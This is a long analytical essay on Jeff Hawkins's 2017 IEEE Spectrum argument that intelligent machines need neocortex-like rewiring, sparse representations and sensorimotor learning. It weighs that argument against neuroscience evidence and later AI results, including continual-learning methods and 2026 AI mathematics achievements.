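# Jeff Hawkins's 2017 essay "What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex"

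## The essay, its setting and its argument

"What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex" is an essay by the American engineer and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins, published in the technology magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2017. Hawkins argues that machines will not be intelligent until engineers give them three properties of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. He calls these properties learning by rewiring, sparse representations and embodiment. Learning by rewiring means growing new connections between brain cells, so that learning is fast and does not erase earlier learning. Sparse representations are patterns in which only a small share of many cells is active at once. Embodiment means learning through movement.

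Hawkins criticized deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting the strengths of their connections. In the abstract of *What intelligent machines need to learn from the Neocortex* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), he acknowledged that these networks had made impressive gains but wrote that they were "still a world away from being intelligent". The full essay also circulates in a retranslation, *What smart machines should learn from the neocortex*, which keeps his argument but not his wording.

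### Hawkins and the special report

Hawkins made his name in consumer electronics. He co-founded Palm Computing in 1992 and brought to market the PalmPilot, a handheld organiser, and the Treo, an early smartphone. In 2004 he set out his view of the brain in the book *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee. In March 2005, according to BrainFacts' *Neuroscience*, he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, another Palm co-founder, and Dileep George, a Stanford graduate student, to develop computer memory modelled on the neocortex. More recently he created the nonprofit Thousand Brains Project to turn his theory into working AI, according to the host in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*.

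Hawkins is a party to the dispute as well as a commentator on it. Numenta sells machine-learning services and researches his thesis, and the Gates Foundation awarded the company $2.7 million to test that thesis, as Quach reported in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* (2024).

The essay appeared in a special report titled "Can We Copy the Brain?". In the introduction, which has the same title, Zorpette (2017) described two themes that dominated talk about the future of computing as Moore's Law, the long run of ever denser chips, began to falter. The themes were quantum computing and machines with something like human cognition, and Zorpette found the second more interesting. The issue covered neuromorphic computing, the attempt to model hardware and software on nervous systems, and included an article by Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi on whether anyone can quantify machine consciousness.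 Hawkins wrote by invitation, and the essay was his first piece describing Numenta's new work on movement and sensation, according to the company's forum announcement, *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*.

Much of the rest was familiar. He had made a similar case in the same magazine in April 2007.

### Neurons and the neocortex

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. It sends signals through a long tail, the axon, and receives them through branching arms, the dendrites. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. When a neuron fires, a burst of electricity runs down the axon and triggers the release of chemicals, which can cause the next neuron to fire or inhibit it (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025).

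According to Hawkins, the human neocortex takes up three quarters of the brain and has about 30 billion neurons, each with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses. It is a sheet 2 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin. Only 1 to 2 percent of its neurons, or 300 to 600 million, are active at any moment. He says that the changing pattern of active neurons is what a person experiences. The neocortex stores a pattern by forming new synapses. Thinking of a friend's face brings back a pattern much like the one that seeing the face produced.

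People share the parts beneath the neocortex with reptiles. The spinal cord handles reflexes, the brainstem runs breathing and heartbeat, and the midbrain governs emotions and simple behaviour. Hawkins later began calling everything outside the neocortex the "old brain".

An artificial neuron is far simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. Learning consists of adjusting the weights.

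### The argument in steps

The essay moves quickly, and some of its premises are easy to miss. Set out in order they are these:

1. The brain is the only example of intelligence, which Hawkins takes to be the ability to learn from the world, to plan and to execute.
2. The neocortex is the part of the brain that produces it.
3. The neocortex runs one algorithm throughout, so anyone who deciphers that algorithm has the principle of the whole.
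4. Artificial neural networks use an oversimplified neuron and leave out what is essential in real ones.
5. Three of the missing things are indispensable: rewiring, sparse representations and embodiment. A future machine may ignore much else in biology, but it may not ignore these.

"Indispensable" is a stronger word than the earlier steps of the argument justify. When only one example of a thing is known, examining it can't show which of its features are necessary and which are incidental. So it helps to ask separately, of each property, whether the brain works this way, whether the property is useful to a machine, and whether a machine could be intelligent without it. Neuroscientists can answer the first question, and engineers can answer the second by building something. Necessity is harder to establish, because finding the property in any number of brains would not prove it, though a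 single intelligent machine without the property would disprove it.

Hawkins has since softened the opening premise. By 2024 he was writing that the human brain is "the only thing that everyone agrees is intelligent", which allows that some people may consider other things intelligent.

The claim that artificial neurons are crude is the safest of the five. According to Quanta Magazine, a deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. But this also shows that extra layers can compensate for simpler units, so it is unclear whether artificial neurons lack anything essential.

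### One algorithm

Hawkins admits that the neocortex looks complicated, with dozens of regions that do different jobs and dozens of types of neuron in several layers. But he is struck that the detailed circuitry is nearly the same in every region, whether it deals with sight, touch or language. He explains that evolution produced one general method of learning, which every region uses, and that the regions differ because they receive different data.

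He gave further reasons in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which he thinks was too little time for many new abilities to evolve but enough for evolution to make more copies of something that already existed. Blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes. People also have skills that evolution did not select for, such as writing software and making ice cream.

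These are decent reasons for a hypothesis, and Hawkins is far from its only supporter in neuroscience, though the field as a whole has not accepted it. The circuitry is similar across regions but not identical, and he concedes that some regions contain an extra type of cell. The argument from evolutionary speed is also open to dispute. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes that the brains of rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans differ in architecture, not just in scale. Wack's article is a theoretical perspective, so it offers a rival explanation without settling which is right.

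If Hawkins is right about the single algorithm, intelligence can come from one fairly simple learning method at large scale. That would also be encouraging for deep learning, which is such a method. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning group, has said that Hawkins helped convince him of the general idea when Ng was a young professor. Hawkins, however, thinks deep learning uses the wrong algorithm.

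### Is the neocortex the organ of intelligence?

Biologists have a more basic objection to the division between neocortex and old brain. Birds and reptiles have a structure called the pallium that is closely related to the mammalian neocortex. The cells in a bird's pallium are arranged differently from those in the neocortex, but some evidence suggests they form similar circuits. Tegan McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons. These findings fit poorly with the idea that mammals became intelligent by acquiring a new organ.

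Besides the neocortex, human thought involves the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain; the cerebellum, at the back of the brain; the hippocampus; and the basal ganglia. The thalamus and cerebellum grew along with the neocortex as humans evolved. Wack goes further and treats intelligence as a property of the whole brain. In this view, the loop between the cortex and thalamus supplies the master timing, and intelligence fails when that timing degrades.

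Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who accepts much of Hawkins's picture, concedes nearly all of this but still thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain differently, separating the brainstem and hypothalamus from a learning subsystem that starts out useless and becomes more helpful to the animal as it learns. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. It goes back to the earliest vertebrates, and people merely have an unusually large and sophisticated one.

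This preserves the essay's premise that engineers could copy how one part of the brain learns without copying everything else. But if the thalamus or the hippocampus is part of the learning machinery, a theory of the neocortex alone may leave out something important. Birds pose another problem for Hawkins, because they suggest that evolution can produce similar intelligence with a differently built organ. Any claim about which features of the neocortex are necessary should first be checked against the features a crow's brain shares.

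### Wings

Hawkins proposes working out which parts of the brain matter for intelligence and leaving out the rest. He answers the traditional objection to copying the brain, that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, with the example of the Wright brothers. They studied birds closely, took the shape of the wing from them and tested it in a wind tunnel. They also saw how birds twist their wings to roll, and built a machine that did the same. For thrust, they used a motor and propeller instead of flapping wings.

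The analogy with the Wright brothers is a convincing argument for studying brains, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that three particular features are indispensable. The Wrights had a wind tunnel, so they could find out which features of a bird produced lift, and flapping turned out to be unnecessary. Balloons had also carried people into the air since 1783 without copying anything from birds. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris sees AI as closer to the balloon example, telling Quanta Magazine that the field is in the process "of discovering new routes to intelligence" and is not re-creating human biology.

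### The verdict on deep learning, and the record since

In 2017 Hawkins judged that AI was good at labelling images and recognising speech but could not reason, plan or act creatively. This was a fair description of how AI handled open-ended problems at the time, though programs that used deep networks were already beating champions at Go, which requires a narrow kind of planning.

Hawkins has changed his examples of what people do better than machines over the years, keeping only the physical tasks. In an earlier talk, *Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, he complained that no computer could recognise pictures, understand language or get through a cluttered room as well as a child. By 2017 he had dropped picture recognition, and the childhood skills he said machines lacked were finding the way around an unknown room and using a pencil. In 2024 he acknowledged that systems built to model language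 could outperform people at it.

Hawkins restated his argument in Fast Company's *For Truly Intelligent AI, We Need to Mimic the Brain’s Sensorimotor Principles*, which appeared no later than 22 November 2024. He wrote it to dispute predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would soon transform science, and he called such claims absurd. He argued that large language models, the deep networks behind ChatGPT, cannot test whether what they have learned is true, because they have no contact with the physical world. He also argued that they "can't discover new knowledge". When a deep network does make a discovery, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins, he thinks the answer was in some sense already in the data, which people had gathered in thousands of experiments.

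Two years later, results in mathematics count against this position. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. By the company's own figures, relayed in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent are fully solved and another 27 percent are solved in special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved within a few months, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

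Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Searching for counterexamples can be done with little insight, so Hawkins's argument would be easier to defend if the machines had done nothing else.

An answer can be a discovery even if it was in some sense already in the data. Every theorem is in a sense contained in its axioms, and mathematicians still make discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own published work in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and he called those solutions "deeply creative". Although the trick was in the literature, seeing that it applied to those two problems was new.

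Mathematics is also a counterexample to the complaint that a language model cannot check its beliefs, because a model with access to a proof checker can detect its errors without eyes or hands. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

Some neuroscientists and computer scientists still deny that AI reasons. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who works on brain-inspired networks, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does. In August 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* why AI does not think or reason like humans. That may well be true, but it is a narrower claim than Hawkins's. He claimed that machines built this way could not reason or create, which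 is false.

His forecast has fared better, at least in part. He expected neuroscience and AI to combine within 20 years, by 2037, and bring on a new epoch of intelligent machines. (In an interview around 2020, he again guessed that understanding the brain well enough would take about 20 years.) Something like that epoch seems to be arriving early, but the two fields are not combining. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo says their paths have diverged.

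### Knowledge that has to come from the world

Proofs need no measurements, but most of science does. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would come once people understood the ideas. So the mathematical record is not enough to answer Hawkins's favourite example. He says a model could read every scientific paper ever written and still be unable to tell us whether there is life on Mars, because somebody has to go and look.

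Hawkins is right, but the same is true of a biologist locked in a library. The example shows that data are missing, not that deep learning would be unable to use them or that a deep network could not steer the rover. Hawkins bases those claims on the statement that deep learning "is not designed to interact with the world", but what a method was designed for is weak evidence about what it can do.

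AlphaFold is better evidence for his view. In 2017 Hawkins hoped for intelligent machines that would talk about protein folding as easily as people talk about staplers. AlphaFold, a deep network, then learned to predict protein shapes, but only because people had spent decades measuring them. A cleverer model cannot make up for measurements that don't exist. Hawkins has good reason to tell Altman that discovering all of physics, if it is possible, would take decades or centuries of building experiments. But the need for experiments would slow a machine with a perfect artificial neocortex just as much.

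The remaining question specific to deep learning is whether an experiment's result changes the learner. A scientist remembers a surprising result and thinks slightly differently afterward. The standard deep network of 2017 stopped learning after training, and teaching it something new tended to damage what it had already learned.

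## Learning by rewiring and sparse representations

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and most of the weights affect most of its outputs. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise cats and then train it on birds alone. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on birds, without checking whether the network can still recognise cats. After enough steps, it may fail on cats altogether. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix the old examples with the new ones, which works but means repeating much of the old training each time the network has to learn something new.

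Hawkins says rewiring lets people keep learning throughout their lives and learn about birds without forgetting cats. His explanation also depends on sparse representations, because the kind of neuron he describes would often respond to the wrong pattern if too many cells were active.

### A neuron with hundreds of detectors

A standard artificial neuron adds all its inputs into a single sum. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015), by Hawkins and his Numenta colleague Subutai Ahmad, starts from a property of dendrites that is missing from this model. Most synapses lie far from the cell body, and one alone has little effect there. But when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on a branch receive signals at nearly the same moment, the branch produces an electrical event called a dendritic spike, which does affect the cell. A short stretch of dendrite can therefore detect one particular combination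 of active cells. If each pattern takes about 20 synapses and a neuron has 6,000 of them, the neuron can recognise roughly 300 patterns.

Experiments have established that dendritic spikes exist, but their function is a matter of theory. In Hawkins and Ahmad's model, a match near the cell body can make the neuron fire, while a match on a more distant branch only raises its voltage part of the way toward the firing threshold. They interpret this partial rise as a prediction that the cell is about to become active. If the expected input arrives, this cell fires slightly before its neighbours and inhibits them, so a predicted input activates fewer cells than an unexpected one.

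This lets a network use context. For example, a network that has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY can't predict from C alone whether D or Y comes next. In the model, different cells represent C in the two sequences, because different branches have primed them, so the network predicts D after ABC and Y after XBC.

Learning consists of growing synapses. Every possible connection has a "permanence" between 0 and 1, which experience raises or lowers. The connection takes effect only if its permanence is above a threshold, such as 0.3, and then it always has the same strength. The learning rule changes only the selected branch of a cell, so learning "bird" on one branch doesn't change the synapses for "cat" on another. Existing synapses can still be changed when an input is unexpected, because the rule then selects the branch that came closest to matching it, which may already hold something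 similar.

Hawkins and Ahmad tested a network of 2,048 small columns with 32 neurons each on an artificial stream of data, in which six-element sequences recurred among random elements. The network reached 50 percent accuracy, the maximum possible, while a version that could not use context reached about 33 percent. When the researchers changed the sequences, accuracy fell and then recovered without separate retraining. Disabling up to about 40 percent of the neurons made little difference. These are good results for continuous learning and robustness, but recovering accuracy on new sequences does not show that the network remembered the old ones, which catastrophic forgetting would erase.

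### Cat, bird and an animal in the bushes

Hawkins calls a sparse representation a "sparse distributed representation", or SDR. In his example, 100 active neurons out of 10,000 represent "cat". Each active neuron stands for some aspect of a cat, such as being furry, having claws or being a pet.

Hawkins contrasts sparse representations with computer memory, where changing one bit can turn a word into an unrelated word. If a few "cat" neurons die, most of the pattern is still there. Patterns can also overlap: "bird" shares the neurons for claws and pets with "cat" but not the ones for fur, so the number of shared neurons shows how similar the two animals are. Several patterns can also be active at once. Someone who glimpses an animal in the bushes may not know whether it was a cat, a dog or a monkey, and the brain can hold all three possibilities by activating all three patterns.

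Some of these advantages do not depend on sparsity. Deep networks also spread information over many units, and the resulting lists of numbers tolerate small errors and are similar when their meanings are similar. Sparse representations should therefore be compared with those in deep networks rather than with computer memory. Sparsity adds the advantage that unrelated patterns are hardly ever confused, which a dendrite relies on when it samples only 20 cells.

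### The chance of a false match

Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations*, calculate how often a branch would respond to the wrong pattern. Let n be the number of cells the branch could connect to, a the number active at one moment, s the number of synapses on the branch and θ the number of them that must be active to set off a dendritic spike. The probability that a random pattern sets it off is

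P = [ Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b), for b from θ to s ] ÷ C(n, a)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The denominator counts all possible patterns of a active cells. The numerator counts the patterns that include at least θ of the s cells to which the branch connects.

For the essay's cat, n is 10,000 and a is 100. Give the branch 20 synapses onto randomly chosen "cat" cells and a threshold of 15, and the same way of counting produces these results:

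| Active cells | Chance that the "cat" branch responds |
|---|---|
| A random pattern of 100 cells | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Three random patterns together | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| A random half of all 10,000 cells | 2 percent |
| "Cat" with 10 of its 100 cells silent | 99.6 percent |
| Another pattern that shares 50 of the "cat" cells | 1.1 percent |

So the branch reliably detects a damaged version of the cat pattern and practically never responds to an unrelated one, even when three patterns are active at once. Unions do have a limit, because around 69 random patterns together would activate half the cells and make false matches common.

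Synapses for several patterns can share a branch. Ahmad and Hawkins give the example of 10 patterns with 25 synapses each, a threshold of 15, and 100 active cells out of 20,000. In this case, the chance of a false match is below one in 10¹¹. They also calculate that the best threshold for a dendritic spike is between 9 and 20 synapses, close to the measured range of 8 to 20. This agreement is encouraging, but experimenters had measured the range first, and the upper limit depends on a judgement that extra synapses would not be worth the energy they use.

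Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that the formula assumes random, uncorrelated patterns. They cite evidence that the cortex reduces correlations between neurons, and they expect sparse patterns to tolerate the correlations that remain. But the essay explains similarity by shared cells, so the patterns for "cat" and "bird" have to be correlated. If they share half their cells, the chance of a false match rises from 5 × 10⁻²⁷ to about 1 in 90. If they share three quarters, the "cat" branch responds to the "bird" pattern more than half the time.

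Hawkins had answered this years before the essay by arguing that a false match is likely to be with something similar in meaning, so it is not really an error, according to Strange Loop 2012 Notes' *Computing Like the Brain*. That is reasonable when the aim is to generalise, but less so when someone has to tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous one. Ahmad and Hawkins argue more convincingly that a whole population of neurons identifies a pattern and can tolerate mistakes by some of its members. The brain can manage with error rates like 1 in 90, but it doesn't achieve 10⁻²⁷ in the cases where confusion is likely.

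### How much the cortex rewires

Hawkins writes that a neuron replaces up to 40 percent of its synapses every day. He gives no source for the figure, and measured rates in the neocortex are far lower.

In *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022) repeatedly imaged the same dendrites in four monkeys and counted their spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory signals. Over a week, about 6.6 percent of spines were new and 6.0 percent disappeared. After two weeks, 85 percent of the original spines remained, and in a 13-year-old monkey 87 percent lasted four months. Weekly imaging could miss spines that appeared and disappeared between sessions, so the team also imaged two young monkeys four hours apart. About 1 percent of spines appeared and 1 percent disappeared. Even if a different 1 percent were replaced every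 four hours, the total would be only about 6 percent a day.

Other measurements vary with age and brain region. Juvenile mice lose 13 to 20 percent of their cortical spines over two weeks and form 5 to 8 percent new ones, according to *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* reports higher turnover, but in a region outside the neocortex.

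The lower figure of 6 percent a week suits Hawkins's theory better than 40 percent a day. If a neuron replaced 40 percent of its synapses a day at random, fewer than 3 percent of today's would survive a week, and it is hard to see how memories could last. At 6 percent a week, a neuron with 6,000 synapses would still gain 360 new ones each week, enough for 18 new patterns of 20 synapses each. Not all of these synapses would last, since Chen and colleagues found that about a third of new spines disappeared within the following week.

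The arrangement of the spines is less favourable to Hawkins. Chen and colleagues found pairs of neighbouring spines more often than chance would produce, but groups of three or more less often. Larger clusters would have supported Hawkins most directly, because his detectors need many synapses near each other. However, up to 20 synapses spread along a branch can also trigger a dendritic spike, so the finding does not refute him.

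There is better evidence that parts of a neuron learn separately. For *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound and then recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. Responses to the sound grew in the tuft, the dendrites farthest from the cell body, but not in the basal dendrites near it. However, the tuft and basal dendrites are whole regions of the cell, and Hawkins's argument requires single branches to learn independently.

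### Silent synapses and fast learning

Hawkins and Ahmad note that growing a synapse can take hours in an adult, which is too slow for the rapid learning the hippocampus is known for. This is a problem for the essay, in which Hawkins uses rewiring to explain why people learn quickly. A person can, for example, remember a face after one meeting.

As a solution, they suggested that a neuron might keep a stock of silent synapses, which are physically in place but pass no signal, and switch them on when needed. In the month the essay appeared, Ozcan (2017), who worked at IBM, made a related proposal in *Filopodia*. Ozcan argued that filopodia, the thin protrusions from which spines can develop, could shorten the time needed to form a synapse.

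Evidence came five years later, when Dimitra Vardalaki, Mark Harnett and Kwanghun Chung at MIT found that about 30 percent of the synapses in the cortex of adult mice are silent (Trafton, 2022, *Silent synapses are abundant in the adult brain*). Neuroscientists had thought that these synapses disappeared early in life. The team physically expanded samples of brain tissue to see very small structures, and found ten times as many filopodia as earlier studies had. The filopodia had NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors. Magnesium blocks NMDA receptors at a neuron's resting voltage, so a synapse with only these receptors passes no current.

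The researchers then released glutamate, the chemical signal, at a filopodium while they sent an electrical current from the cell body. AMPA receptors accumulated and the synapse began to work. The same treatment had no effect on mature synapses. *Learning with filopodia and spines* (Albesa-González and Clopath, 2024) reports that some filopodia started to look like spines within minutes, and it presents a computer model based on the finding. In the model's simulations, filopodia compete strongly to become spines, while established spines resist change, which protects older memories.

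This supports the most important part of Hawkins's account, that the adult cortex can add memories without overwriting the synapses that hold old ones. It remains uncertain how common the mechanism is. Filopodia made up only about 4 percent of the protrusions Chen and colleagues saw in macaques, and fewer than 2 percent of those filopodia became spines within four hours. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* (Wildenberg, Li and colleagues, 2023) found very few filopodia in adult mouse cortex using electron microscopy, but it counted only protrusions without a postsynaptic structure. Differences in method may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

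Brains also learn quickly by strengthening synapses that already work. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how, in the hippocampus, a single electrical event in a dendrite can strengthen inputs that were active within seconds of it. So new wiring is one of several ways brains learn, and probably not the fastest.

### Do artificial networks already rewire themselves?

In 2017 a reader of the blog Conscious Entities objected that every artificial neural network "rewires" itself, because that is how such a network learns. The reader found Hawkins's point about sparse representations stronger.

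The objection is largely right. If a weight goes from zero to another value, the network in effect gains a connection. A silent synapse that switches on is a biological version of the same thing, and whether to call it a new connection or a stronger one is a matter of taste.

Choosing connections matters when a neuron can have only a few. There are about 17 trillion ways to connect a neuron to 10 of 100 candidates, so the choice stores about 44 bits of information. Setting 10 fixed connections to one of four strengths stores only 20 bits. A cortical neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the cells around it, so rewiring can add a lot to what it stores. But a unit in a dense artificial layer already has a weight for each of its 100 inputs, so growing connections would add nothing.

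The objection doesn't account for which connections change. Ordinary training spreads each correction over most of the network. In Hawkins's neuron, a correction affects only one branch, and few other memories use that branch because activity is sparse. This isolation prevents forgetting, and engineers could provide it without growing new connections. Hawkins seems to allow for this, since he writes that intelligent machines need not reproduce the complexity of biological neurons as long as they have the capabilities that dendrites and rewiring provide.

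### Sparsity and dendrites in deep networks

Numenta tried both ideas in ordinary deep networks. For *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019), Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman removed most of the connections from small image and speech networks and kept only the most strongly driven units in a layer active. These networks were about as accurate as dense ones on clean data and more accurate when the researchers added noise, as one would expect from the mathematics of SDRs.

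In *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), Abhiram Iyer and colleagues added dendrites to artificial neurons. Each neuron computes the usual weighted sum, but also has several dendritic segments that receive a signal about the context, such as the current task. The segment that responds most strongly turns the neuron's output up or down, and only the most active neurons in the layer send output. Different tasks therefore use different, partly overlapping groups of neurons, and training doesn't change the inactive ones. The network learned up to 100 versions of a digit-recognition task in succession, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and forgot much less than a standard network. In a separate test on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the context signal directly identified the task, which is information no animal receives.

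This design is the closest of these to Hawkins's neuron, but it still learns by adjusting weights with backpropagation, the standard method of deep learning, and doesn't grow synapses. Its success is evidence that separate branches and sparse activity are useful and that literal rewiring isn't necessary.

Large language models have become sparse for a different reason, which is to save computation. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any one piece of text. That is about 3 percent, not far from the 1 to 2 percent of neurons that Hawkins says are active in the neocortex. But activity inside a chosen expert can be dense, and every piece of text also passes through layers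 that all subjects share. Training on new material changes those layers, so a mixture of experts can forget too.

Work on continual learning, which means learning new things over time without losing old ones, has come closer to Hawkins's idea. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a language model that has a large bank of memory slots and reads only a few at a time. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. Its score on older questions then fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent after training that changed all the weights and 71 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods.

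As in Hawkins's proposal, the model stores a new memory in a small part of the system that old memories rarely use. It achieves the effect he wanted without his biological mechanism, since its slots are not dendrites and it forms no new connections.

Language models can also learn immediately from the text in their context, without changing their weights. This is faster than growing a synapse, but the model loses the knowledge when the text is removed, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Hawkins asked for learning that is both fast and lasting. Deep learning can do each separately, but combining them in one system is still difficult.

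## Learning through movement

Rewiring and sparse patterns would explain how a brain stores what it learns, and Hawkins's third property, embodiment, concerns how it acquires that knowledge. He asks the reader to imagine picking up a stapler for the first time, having never seen one. A person would look at it from different angles, run their fingers over it, turn it round, and push and pull to find out what it does. Each movement changes what the senses pick up, and from these changes the person learns how the stapler looks, feels and behaves. Hawkins considers this the brain's main way of learning.

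A machine could learn this way without a physical body, as long as it could change what it senses by moving. *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* gives the example of a program that "moves" through the web by following links and opening files, and learns how the web is laid out much as a person learns a building by walking through it. This definition is broad enough that a lot of present-day software meets it.

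### Helmholtz's moving eyes

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed in the 19th century that although our eyes move three or four times a second, the world looks still. He concluded that the brain takes these movements into account. The same goes for touch, since the brain can make little sense of what a fingertip feels without registering that the finger has moved. Combining sensation with movement is called sensorimotor integration.

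Researchers agree that the brain learns through movement but disagree about where this happens. In the essay, Hawkins reports that Numenta has found it in every region of the neocortex, as part of the ordinary processing of sensations. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) write in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that most theories leave movement out or confine it to particular regions.

Hawkins (2017) explained to an audience at MIT, in *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, that Numenta reached its conclusion by reasoning about a coffee cup. If you move a finger over your own cup without looking, you expect to feel the lip at the top or the rough patch on the bottom before the finger lands, and you would notice if either felt wrong. To have that expectation, your brain must know that the object is the cup and where on the cup the finger will land. Knowing the finger's position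 relative to your body is not enough, because the cup could be anywhere.

Hawkins regards his argument about a finger touching a cup as a deduction. It shows that some part of the brain keeps track of the finger's place on the cup, but not that every region does. He extends the claim to every region because the brain has a detailed expectation for each patch of skin. But a single model of the cup somewhere in the brain could supply a separate prediction for each patch.

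### A photograph and a CAD file

Hawkins explains what location adds by comparing a photograph with a computer-aided design (CAD) file. A photograph is a flat grid of visual details that records how an object looked from one position. A CAD file gives each detail a location in three-dimensional space. Software can use a CAD file of a stapler to work out how the stapler looks from behind or whether it fits in a drawer, which it can't do from one photograph of the front.

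A CAD file gives locations in the object's own reference frame, a system of coordinates fixed to the object, so a cup's handle has the same location whether the cup is upright or upside down. Hawkins claims that every region of the neocortex learns models of this kind by converting each movement into a location on the object and pairing that location with what the senses detect there.

He thinks this explains why the neocortex needs only four levels of processing to recognise an image while deep networks often need 100, and why it can learn a new object from a few movements while deep networks need millions of examples. Hawkins and colleagues now write that the hippocampal complex can learn new objects rapidly, while the neocortex learns more slowly. This complicates his comparison of learning speeds, because a person who learns a new object such as a stapler in a minute would be relying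 heavily on the hippocampal complex, which the essay leaves out.

### How a column recognises a mug

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui published a detailed model in the journal *Frontiers in Neural Circuits* in October 2017. Its basic unit is the cortical column, a vertical section of the neocortex less than a millimetre across.

Each column in the model has two layers of cells. The input layer receives a feature, such as an edge, and the feature's location on the object, and forms a sparse pattern unique to that combination. This layer is the same kind of network that learned ABCD and XBCY, except that the location now provides the context. The output layer has one pattern for the whole object, which stays the same while the finger moves. If the touches so far fit several objects, the patterns for all of them are active together, and each new touch eliminates some.

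Here is a small example with four objects, for which a column has learned what a finger feels at three locations:

| Object | Side | Top | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | curved surface | rim | handle |
| Soda can | curved surface | rim | curved surface |
| Teapot | curved surface | knob | handle |
| Ball | curved surface | curved surface | curved surface |

A finger touches the side of an object and feels a curved surface, which fits all four candidates. It then feels a rim at the top, which only the mug and the can have there. Finally, it feels a handle at the back, so the object is the mug. The touches can come in any order, but each feature must match the object at the location where the finger felt it. A curved surface at the top would have ruled out the mug, even though a mug has curved surfaces elsewhere.

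Suppose three fingers touch the object at once, each with its own column. The side finger's column can't rule anything out. The top finger's column narrows the object down to the mug or the can, and the back finger's column narrows it down to the mug or the teapot. Only the mug fits all three, and connections between the output layers let the columns find this common answer. Hawkins calls this voting, although columns in this model eliminate candidates rather than count a majority.

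Numenta tested the model with a virtual hand built in a game engine. The hand touched CAD models of about 80 household objects from the YCB set, a collection made for robotics research. Each layer of each column had 4,096 neurons, for a total of about 24,000 with three fingers. With one finger, the model confused many objects after one touch, did very well after six and was almost certain to be right after ten. With enough columns, one touch could be sufficient. The number of touches needed varied because a distinctive feature narrows down the possibilities faster than a common one.

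This shows that the mechanism can work if a column receives the location of its finger on the object. In these simulations, Numenta supplied that location. Hawkins told his audience that at that stage he did not know how the brain could derive it, and called it "that magic signal".

### What experimenters have measured

Grid cells, in an older part of the brain called the entorhinal cortex, keep track of where an animal is in a room. They update the location by adding up the animal's movements, so they work even in the dark. By the time of the talk, Hawkins had proposed that every column in the neocortex has similar cells in its lowest layer, layer 6, which track a fingertip's location on a cup as grid cells track a rat's location in a room.

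Parts of this account are based on measurements. As far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to brain areas that control movement. Information about movement also reaches layer 6 of the primary visual cortex, an area that many theories treat as a simple edge detector. So the neocortex seems to combine sensation with movement very widely, as the essay claims.

There is much less evidence for object models in every column. Several teams have found activity resembling that of grid cells in other parts of the neocortex. The closest match is a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, in which people learned how coloured circles were arranged within a larger object. Activity in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the head, encoded the circles' relative positions in a grid-like way. But the study covered only one region and did not identify which layer the activity came from. Hawkins and colleagues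 concede that there is "no conclusive evidence" of object reference frames in all columns or of grid cells in layer 6. This concession carries more weight than their list of supporting studies, because they have every interest in finding such evidence.

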